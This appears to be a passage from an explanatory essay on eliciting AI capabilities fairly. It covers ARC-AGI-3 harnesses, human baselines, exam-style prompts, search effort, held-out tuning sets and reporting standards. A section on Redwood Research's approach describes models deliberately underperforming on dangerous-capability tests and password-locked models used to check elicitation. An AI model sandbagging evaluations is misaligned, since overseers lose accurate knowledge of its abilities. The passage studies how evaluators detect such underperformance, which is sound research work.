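The adapter score more accurately measures how well Astra can learn these games, because the Standard score mixes that ability with note-taking. The Standard score is safer for comparing Astra with another company's model, at least until ARC Prize has tested both models with their own memory features. ARC Prize now reports the two results separately, although in April it had said that its official leaderboard would use no harness. Even then, some software had to decide what the model would see before each move.

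Mixing the two harnesses gives a misleading picture of progress. TNW admits that its own launch coverage set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% without saying that Sol had played under the Standard harness. That comparison spread widely. The difference of 92.1 points has two parts:

99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2

The first part compares the two models under the Standard harness, and the second is Astra's gain from the adapter. So Astra is a much better player than Sol, but about 40% of the advertised difference came from changing the harness.

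Sol's 38.3% with OpenAI's settings can't fill the gap in this comparison, because it comes from the public games. The foundation's April paper describes those games as easier than the Semi-Private ones, while its testing policy describes them as harder.

### One set-up, the best set-up or equal effort

Any comparison of models needs a rule for how much the set-up may vary between them. Suppose an evaluator tests models A and B under three such rules and gets these hypothetical scores.

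| Rule | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common prompt | 70 | 66 | A |
| Ten hours of tuning for each model | 74 | 76 | B |
| The best set-up anyone has built for each | 81 | 77 | A |

The common prompt happens to suit A, so tuning helps B more, and B takes the lead. A leads again under the third rule because its developer spent a year building a scaffold, while B's developer spent a week.

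#### One set-up for all

A common set-up is cheap, and anyone can repeat the test. It also keeps human ingenuity out of the score, which was the foundation's main concern, so no developer can climb the ranking by hiring more engineers to tune prompts. Its researchers built harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the full public set. One of these harnesses, made at Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without the harness.

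*ARC-AGI-3* takes this as clear evidence that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to new games. But neither game was among the three that the researchers had worked on, so the example shows that the gains carried over to one new game and not to another. That is still a good reason for caution, because a score that depends so heavily on whether the engineers' strategy happens to fit the game is weak evidence of how the model would handle a game nobody had prepared for.

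Applying the same set-up to every model can still disadvantage some more than others. Changing the prompts changed the models' ranking on five of the seven benchmarks that Aali and colleagues tested. Discarding private reasoning is presumably most harmful to models that do most of their reasoning privately.

#### The best set-up for each

To find out what models can do, an evaluator should use the best set-up for each one, because a shared set-up may suit only some of them. Developers know which settings they trained a model to use, and serious users will generally adopt them. Using the best set-up is also the safest of the three rules for judging danger, since an attacker has no reason to use a neutral prompt.

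But "best" needs a limit. The foundation has published a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves people made. For official scores, the foundation therefore rules out set-ups made by people who know the particular games and set-ups that include strategies for this type of game. The Provider Adapter stays within those limits because it uses only general features. Even so, a ranking under this rule compares products as well as models, so a capable model from a small company may lose because the company hasn't built good memory features.

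#### Equal effort for each

Comparing models after equal tuning effort appeals to a buyer who will have to do the tuning. If a company can spare one engineer for ten hours, it wants to know which model will be better after that work. An independent evaluator can do the same work on both models, so a developer's larger budget doesn't give its model an advantage.

The result depends on the amount of effort, though. Suppose A starts at 70 and gains 0.4 points per hour of tuning, while B starts at 66 and gains 1 point per hour. After t hours they are level when

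70 + 0.4t = 66 + t

which gives t = 6.7 hours. A buyer who will spend an afternoon on tuning should choose A, and one who will spend two days should choose B. Hours are also an imperfect measure of effort, because an engineer who has worked with A for a year will get more out of ten hours with A than with B.

I would expect most published rankings to need the first rule and most purchasing decisions to need the third.

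### Comparing models with people

Claims that a model has reached human level need the same kind of rule for the people it is compared with. On OpenAI's launch page for Astra, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt describes the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The claim is based on a run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, in which Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

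The adapter is the right harness for this comparison because people also remember their reasoning between moves. For the human side, the foundation recruited members of the public in San Francisco and gave them no instructions for the games. Each person tried about nine games in a 90-minute session, with one attempt and at most 30 minutes per game.

ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is easy to misread. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it. If a fifth of the population can solve a game, the chance that at least two of ten random testers will do so is

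1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 62%

A game that four in five people fail can therefore easily qualify. The 100% describes what at least a few people in a group of ten can do, and it is wrong to compare it with a single model's score as if it were a typical person's result. OpenAI estimates from the published records of human play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Sol's 38.3% was fairly close to that average, but its 13.3% under the official harness was not. OpenAI is an interested party, but the average tester's score is a more relevant comparison than the 100%.

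The baseline for moves also overstates how well people do, because it includes only testers who completed the level. Astra beat the typical successful player, which is harder than beating the typical player.

Other differences favoured the model. It could reason at length before a move without losing points, while people had a time limit and long pauses tried their patience. But people who had already played eight games had some idea what to expect from the ninth, whereas the model's notes last for only one game. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these differences.

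The benchmark does not measure cost. The participants' basic fee works out to about $13 per game attempted. If the Semi-Private set still contains the 55 games it had in April, Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code. Astra wrote map readers, simulators and search programs for particular games. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. An employer whose staff have computers might reasonably want to know how well the model works with tools, but the fair comparison would then be with people who could also write programs.

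#### The same treatment or equivalent treatment?

A fair comparison should give people and models equivalent information and help where these affect the ability being tested, but the format can differ. The human testers saw coloured pictures and pressed buttons, while models received the grid as text and replied in text. Showing people thousands of colour codes would have tested their eyesight and patience. Lampinen set a good precedent by giving language models examples in place of the instructions and practice that people had received.

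An evaluator can match conditions by giving the model more help or by comparing it with a human who had less. Suppose a newspaper compares a model's first draft of the flood article with a staff writer's published one. The writer had a briefing, years of practice with the house style and two rounds of comments from an editor. The newspaper could give the model a comparable briefing, sample articles and the same editor. Or it could compare the model's first draft with the writer's first draft, before the editor saw it.

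The first comparison is closer to the newspaper's real choice, because the newspaper will edit whatever it publishes. The second shows more about what the writer and the model each contribute. Neither can match every condition, because nothing in a prompt corresponds exactly to the writer's years of practice. Chakrabarty and colleagues sensibly gave writers and models the same excerpts and descriptions of style, though the writers could still draw on their graduate training and the models on their own training.

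### When the prompt sounds like an exam

Benchmark prompts often sound like exams, with requests to show every step and follow strict rules, while people at work tend to ask for a quick answer. If a model does better on the exam version, the score may overstate what ordinary users will get. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, tested for this effect in gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of OpenAI's open reasoning model. They gave it the same tasks in two wordings, at medium and high reasoning effort, with 19 to 50 runs per condition.

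In arithmetic, the exam wording made the model's reasoning about 300 to 360 characters longer. Accuracy rose by 2 points at medium effort and 12 points at high effort. But the share of replies containing only a number, as the practical version required, fell by about 40 points. A company whose software accepts only a number would lose far more from the wordier replies than it would gain from the higher accuracy.

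The pattern was similar when the model had to repair short pieces of code. At high effort, the exam wording raised the share of replies in the required format by 26 points but didn't change the share whose content passed the checks. An evaluator who scored only the format would have reported this as an improvement in code repair.

A second group of tests used exam-style headings in Urdu. Accuracy was 8 points higher than with casual English headings at medium effort and 12.5 points lower at high effort. With 24 runs per condition, 12.5 points is a difference of three answers, or roughly one standard error. Chance could easily produce even the 12-point gain in arithmetic, with 50 runs. The evidence that exam wording changes accuracy is therefore very weak, although the change in style is large and consistent.

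The paper attributes the change to the "scent" of evaluation, but much of it has a simpler explanation. The exam prompts asked the model to show its work, and the practical prompts asked for only the answer. A model that follows instructions will write more when asked to show its work, whether or not the prompt resembles a test.

The reference test has a related problem. Its two versions had different rules for success, so their scores measure different things. The exam version required exactly three DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications), and the model complied in only 35% of runs at medium effort and 25% at high effort. The practical version let it admit uncertainty and give no DOIs. The model scored 100% on this version, although about three quarters of its replies contained no reference.

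The study has other limits. It covers one small model, it checks code only by searching for expected patterns without running it, and its authors work for or with an AI company. Other evaluators can borrow the paired design from Ahmed and colleagues, with stricter control over the wording. For the flood article, one prompt could come from an editor who needs the piece for the website, and the other could include a note that a panel of experts will grade it. The length, sources, house style and marking would stay the same. If the model sources the article carefully only when told about the grading, readers of the benchmark should know that an ordinary request may produce worse work.

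### What the designers need to justify

A benchmark's designers should be able to explain how each restriction helps them measure the ability they want to test. The foundation explains several features of ARC-AGI-3 well. The games wait for the player's move because the designers wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes. They contain no words or cultural symbols, so a player can't win through general knowledge.

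Scoring rules need the same kind of argument. The foundation squares h / a in the level score to separate near-human play more clearly from wasteful play. A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline therefore gets 25% instead of the 50% it would get without the square. The choice is defensible, but it makes an inefficient model look worse for the same play.

The designers also have to say how far the result applies beyond the tasks. Although Astra has nearly reached the benchmark's maximum score under one harness, ARC Prize doesn't claim that it is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems. A benchmark that supplies good sources with every article would need a similar caveat, because it doesn't test whether the model can recognise a bad source.

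## How much effort is enough, and what should be reported?

If a model writes a good flood article on the third prompt, the evaluator can stop looking for a better one, but after thirty failed prompts the evaluator still has to decide whether to try another.

No finite search can prove that the next set-up won't work. Suppose an evaluator picks 30 set-ups at random from the permitted set C and the model fails with all of them. If a share q of the set-ups in C would work, the chance of 30 failures in a row is

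(1 − q)³⁰

If one set-up in ten works, the chance that thirty set-ups picked at random all fail is about 4%. If one in twenty works, it is 21%. Thirty failures are therefore good evidence that fewer than a tenth of the set-ups work, but a user needs only one that does. As a rule of thumb, after n failures and no successes, the share that works could still be as high as 3/n. Skilled evaluators don't pick at random, so their failures are stronger evidence than this, though nobody can calculate how much stronger.

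### Matching the effort to the claim

One sound success is enough to show that a model can do something, though stronger claims need more evidence. A success is sound if luck is unlikely to explain it, the model had no help from outside C, and the grader was right. One accurate, well-written article of 800 words meets this standard, unlike a single correct multiple-choice answer, which could be a lucky guess.

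| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can write a publishable article from sources | One article that expert judges accept |
| It usually does so | Many topics under one fixed set-up |
| Our staff will get such articles from it | Many topics, with the prompts and tools that the staff will use |
| It can't do so under set-ups of this kind | A serious search through C and an explanation for each kind of failure |
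| Nobody with access to it could get it to do so | All of that, plus fine-tuning, testers as able as the likely users, and new tests as methods improve |

Evaluators who report a score without a serious search should present it as a lower bound. According to Starace, METR does this with its time horizons. For the paper that introduced time horizons, METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the rest.

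Ranking models may take less effort than measuring their absolute scores. Starace cites research by Ndzomga on 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks, in which changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the order of the models stable. Aali and colleagues, however, found that the order changed on five of seven benchmarks. Models with very different scores will probably keep their order under any reasonable set-up, but closely matched models may switch places.

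When a decision has a threshold, the effort needed depends on how close the score is to it. Suppose a developer will add safeguards once a model can solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks. If the model scores 5% after a day's work on the set-up, another week of work is unlikely to change the decision. Even a gain of 29 points, the gap between two scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would bring the score only to 34%. If the model scores 40%, the same gain would take it well past the threshold, so the developer should keep working. The 29-point gap comes from one model on one benchmark, so a cautious developer would allow for a larger gain.

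*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a collection of recommended practices for AI developers, likewise accepts weak elicitation as long as the developer is running the full evaluation well by the time a model crosses a danger threshold.

METR's stopping rule, which is to fix every spurious failure and address the other major types of failure, gives evaluators a practical minimum. They can also track how much their recent work has raised the score. If ten more hours raised it by 1 point and the score's standard error is 3 points, they can't tell whether the extra work helped.

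### The AI Security Institute's protocol

The AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. So it gave its researchers a common checklist with three aims.

For scientific rigour, researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, and run a small pilot study. They also keep answers and other information from the test out of the tuning process. In the flood example, the baseline would be the article the model writes from the ordinary assignment. Researchers need it to tell what the later work added.

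The institute's researchers write up their experiments in a consistent format, including the techniques that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat the same work. This also helps readers, because a report that describes only the prompt that worked doesn't show whether the researchers tried two prompts or two hundred.

The checklist's guidance on craftsmanship covers prompts and scaffolds. Researchers who follow it look for egregious failures and fix them, check that the model has suitable tools, and try every known prompting technique that might help, including step-by-step reasoning, though they cannot try every possible prompt. The institute considers the norms for the more intuitive parts of this work to be still evolving and has set up a working group to develop them.

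The institute's summary doesn't specify how many prompts or hours are enough for a search. A universal number would make little sense if methods transfer between models as poorly as the institute says, since a month spent on last year's model couldn't replace work on this year's.

### When does a low score limit the risk?

Redwood Research examines the hardest claim in the table, that a model will not exceed some level of danger in use. It divides the evaluation into four steps. The developer first chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of hidden weaknesses a model inserts into a company's code each month. The developer then builds a similar test task, gets the model's best performance on it, and estimates from the result how much harm the model could do in practice. A thorough search for the best set-up covers only the third step, so it helps little if the test task doesn't resemble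 the danger.

Part of the risk comes from people who would misuse the model. Skilled testers can stand in for them, but only for a time, because scaffolds and training methods keep improving. If a developer keeps the model on secure servers, it can repeat the evaluation periodically and respond if the result gets worse. Once it has published the weights, it can still repeat the evaluation but can no longer withdraw the model.

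The other part of the risk is that the model may do more in use than it did in the test. A developer can address this by prompting a "helpful-only" version of the model, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing. The developer then lists the reasons the model might still underperform, and argues that training has removed most of them and that the rest are unlikely. This works well for a general reluctance to do harmful tasks, because the reluctance would show up often during training and the developer would have many chances to correct it. It works less well for deliberate underperformance, which can escape detection even in a careful evaluation.

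Another way is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous skill and then test it on separate tasks. Redwood Research breaks the case for this method into three claims: a model that underperforms on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks, training penalises that underperformance, and the penalty removes it. Any of these claims can be false. If a developer has only ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, none of the five may resemble the task that matters most. If the training tasks are too similar to the test tasks, the model may learn a skill it didn't have.

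Human demonstrations can also teach the model a worse method than its own. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did. Training an agent to work more like a person might therefore make it look weaker.

#### Testing the search itself

Developers can check their elicitation methods on the password-locked models that METR also recommends, because they already know what those models can do. If L is the locked score, K the score with the password and E the best score that testers reach without it, they have recovered a share

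(E − L) / (K − L)

of the hidden ability. With invented scores of 10% locked, 70% with the password and 64% after elicitation, the share is 54/60, or 90%.

Redwood Research points out two limits of such tests. Developers built these models to underperform, so methods that restore their performance may not work on a model that underperforms for another reason. The tests also show only whether a method can recover performance someone has already observed, so even a perfect result doesn't show that the method would find an unseen ability or set an upper limit on what a model can do.

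The tests are still useful despite these limits, because a method that recovers hidden abilities in several very different models is more likely to work on the next one. Redwood Research considers how well elicitation works to be a messy empirical question, and it accepts simplified arguments from developers who state them clearly and have good reasons for them. It also suggests a safety margin to allow for imprecise elicitation, which is another reason to look at how far a score is from the threshold.

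### The luck of the best prompt

Trying more set-ups makes an evaluator less likely to miss a good set-up, but more likely to mistake a lucky score for evidence of one. Suppose ten prompts each have a true accuracy of 77% on questions like those in GPQA Diamond. On the benchmark's 198 questions, each prompt's score has a standard error of about 3 points. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest will be on average 1.54 standard errors, or about 4.6 points, above the true accuracy, at nearly 82%.

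In practice all ten prompts face the same questions, which makes their scores rise and fall together. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two prompts, the expected excess for ten prompts is

1.54 × 3 × √(1 − ρ)

| Equally good prompts tried | Excess if scores are independent | Excess if ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points | 3.8 points |

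Even 2.3 points could change the order of two closely matched models, especially if the evaluator tried ten prompts on one and only one on the other. Rerunning the best-scoring prompt on the same questions removes only part of the excess, because the prompt may happen to suit those 198 questions and would suit them again.

The remedy is to choose the set-up using some tasks and report the score on others. The International Network recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets. The evaluator reads the model's answers to an exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, compares set-ups on a tuning set with 70 to 80% of the tasks, and uses the remaining 20 to 30% once, for the final score.

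This division leaves few questions for the final score when a benchmark is small. With 4 of the 198 questions used for exploration and 145 for tuning, only 49 remain, and the standard error rises to 6 points. The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, so an evaluator with only a few prompts to compare could tune on 46 questions and test on 148, which would lower the standard error to 3.5 points. With so few tuning questions, the evaluator will often miss the best of several similar prompts, but this does little harm if the prompts perform almost equally well.

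The evaluator also turns the test set into a tuning set by changing the prompt after a disappointing result and running the test again. The evaluator then needs new tasks to get an unbiased score.

### A study of article writing

The same principles can shape a study for the publisher who wants to know whether a model can write encyclopedia articles from supplied sources. The study has five arms, or versions of the set-up, and uses the same topics in each:

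- The plain brief contains the title, six sources and a request for an encyclopedia article.
- The repaired brief adds the audience, length, house style and general grading criteria, with a standing instruction to check the draft against the sources.
- The exemplar arm adds three published articles on other subjects to the repaired brief.
- In the self-revision arm, the model revises its draft from the repaired brief twice, using the same general criteria.
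- In the human-comments arm, it revises a copy of that draft twice, using an editor's comments.

Before the study begins, the evaluator uses separate topics to check that the full brief reaches the model and the full article comes back. The evaluator has to fix any software fault in all five arms. Otherwise, the plain and repaired briefs might produce different results only because one of them was too long for the software.

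Both kinds of revision start from the same draft, so the difference between the results shows what the editor added. These arms leave out the example articles so that the effect of revision can be measured separately from the effect of examples. The study therefore won't measure how well examples and revision work together, and a publisher who plans to combine them would need a sixth arm to test the combination.

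The topics should be recent events without a published encyclopedia article, so that the model can't reproduce one it saw in training. A few go into an exploratory set and about a dozen into a tuning set, where the evaluator settles the wording of the briefs and chooses the example articles. The rest are for the final comparison.

#### How many topics?

The number of topics depends on the smallest difference that matters to the publisher. Let δ be that difference on a 10-point scale and s the standard deviation, from topic to topic, of the difference between two arms. The study compares the repaired brief with the plain one, the exemplar and self-revision arms with the repaired brief, and human comments with self-revision. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5% over these four comparisons and have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ, it needs about

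n = (3.34 × s / δ)²

topics. If a pilot suggests that s is 2 points and the publisher cares about a difference of 1 point, n is 45. Five arms then produce 225 articles. If three judges spend 15 minutes on each, the judging takes about 169 hours, probably far more than the rest of the study. A publisher who cares only about differences of 1.5 points needs 20 topics and 75 hours of judging.

The International Network describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that evaluators document, review and approve the experiments, and even draft the report of the results, before they get access to the model. Here the plan should name the four comparisons, the number of topics, and the rules for handling crashes and refusals. It should also require the evaluator to submit the first complete article from each arm, because choosing the best of several would let luck affect the results.

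#### Blind judges

The judges should be experienced editors, because the general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment hardly agreed with one another about quality. The same three judges read all five articles on a topic without knowing which arm produced them, so a strict judge is equally strict with every arm. The judges will know more about the flood by the fifth article than they did at the first, so each judge reads the articles in a different random order to spread this advantage across the arms.

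The editor who writes the comments can't also be a judge, as in Epoch AI's newsletter test.

Each judge scores the article and decides whether it is publishable after light editing. Someone else checks its facts against the sources. The report should include how often the judges agreed. Mixing in some articles by staff writers also helps, because a score of 6.4 means little unless the publisher knows how the same judges would score its own writers.

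A language model can do some of the grading on the tuning topics, where mistakes matter less. The International Network advises checking such a grader against human judgements on a representative sample. This check is especially important for prose, because GPT-4o often preferred the machine-written text that experts rejected.

#### What the results might look like

The following results are invented. They assume that a staff writer needs 120 minutes to write an article from scratch and does so whenever the judges reject the model's version. The minutes per draft include ten for a final reading and, in the last arm only, another 35 for comments.

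| Arm | Average score | Accepted, out of 45 | Staff minutes per draft | Staff minutes per published article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain brief | 5.0 | 7 | 10 | 111 |
| Repaired brief | 6.4 | 18 | 10 | 82 |
| Exemplars | 6.6 | 20 | 10 | 77 |
| Self-revision | 6.5 | 19 | 10 | 79 |
| Human comments | 7.7 | 32 | 45 | 80 |

The last column is the time per draft plus the share of rejected articles times 120 minutes. For human comments, that is 45 + 13/45 × 120, or about 80 minutes.

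In this example, repairing the brief more than doubles the number of accepted articles at no extra cost per article. The gains from the examples and self-revision are too small to distinguish from chance. The editor's comments clearly improve the articles, but they take as much staff time as they save. A publisher could still use them for the better quality, or because editors are easier to hire than writers.

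The evaluator should report each arm separately because each measures something different. The plain brief shows what a hurried user gets, while the repaired brief is the fairest single measure of the model working alone. If every arm had failed, the publisher would have good reason not to buy the model for this work, but the study wouldn't rule out that fine-tuning or another scaffold could help.

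### What published studies leave out

Gringras and Salahshoor's audit shows how far the academic literature is from this kind of reporting. Its best-known result is easy to misread as a measure of poor prompting. The September 2026 revision reports a median "publication elicitation gap" of 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. For each study, the gap is

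index of the best model then available − index of the best model tested

This formula doesn't include the prompt, tools or token budget, so two studies that ran GPT-4 on the same day would have the same gap even if one elicited its capabilities carefully and the other carelessly. The whole gap therefore comes from the choice of older or weaker models. Poor prompting could make the published results even more misleading, but the index gap doesn't measure that effect.

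The median covers 12,668 papers. Starace cites an earlier value of 10.85 and describes the audit as covering 4,766 papers, but 4,766 is the number of papers whose full text the researchers could read.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the tests. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Assuming no delay instead raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median was 3.52. Those papers may not be typical, since medical studies gave a date far more often than coding studies.

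Some papers name the model only as "ChatGPT", which has run on several models. The main analysis assumes these papers all used a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. When the researchers instead inferred the model from the date, the median gap fell to 9.01 points. Progress averaged about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026. At that pace, the main estimate of 10.45 points corresponds to ten months, and the estimate from dated papers corresponds to a little over three months. By either estimate, the typical study tested a model behind the best one available, and the estimated gap has widened by about 4 points a year.

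The audit checked what the full texts of papers disclosed about elicitation. Of these, 71.9% described their prompting strategy, but only 5.6% of those testing a model that could use tools stated whether it had any. Across all 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to their model. Among papers from 2026, the rate was still only 3%. These figures don't measure whether the researchers' choices were good.

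Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how weaknesses in a set-up could combine. If nine weaknesses each left 95% of the model's performance, together they would leave 0.95⁹, or 63%. In their example for SWE-bench Verified, nine weaknesses reduce the score from 80.8% to 9.9%. Only three of the nine reductions rest on direct measurements from that benchmark, and each of those also involves a change of model. The multiplication assumes that the effects are independent. The example shows how small losses can add up, but it would be a mistake to quote it as a measured effect of poor elicitation.

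The proposed VERSIO-AI checklist has 13 items for improving reporting. Three are essential: the exact model version, the kind of capability claim (for example, about the best available models or about a cheaper tier), and whether reasoning was on. Its creators estimate that reporting these three would take about two sentences in a typical paper. Those sentences would have removed much of the uncertainty about "ChatGPT". But none of the 13 headings mentions grading, separate tuning tasks or the number of set-ups the researchers tried, and readers need all of these to judge whether a score is too low or too high.

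### What a report must disclose

- **Claim:** what the score is meant to show, which set-ups the evaluator permitted, and why.
- **Model:** the exact version, the company hosting it, the access route and the dates of the tests.
- **Set-up:** the full prompts, example articles, tools and scaffold, with the reasoning and sampling settings and whether safeguards were on.
- **Limits:** the token, time and cost limits, and how many runs reached them.
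- **Tasks:** how many there were, and which ones the evaluator used for tuning and for the final score.
- **Search:** every set-up tried, including those that failed, with the hours and money spent on each model.
- **Human help:** who gave it, what they contributed, and how long it took.
- **Grading:** the criteria, who or what applied them, whether the judges were blind, how well they agreed, and how errors and refusals counted.
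- **Results:** a separate score for each set-up with its uncertainty, the number of attempts behind it, the main causes of failure, and the full logs where the evaluator can share them.
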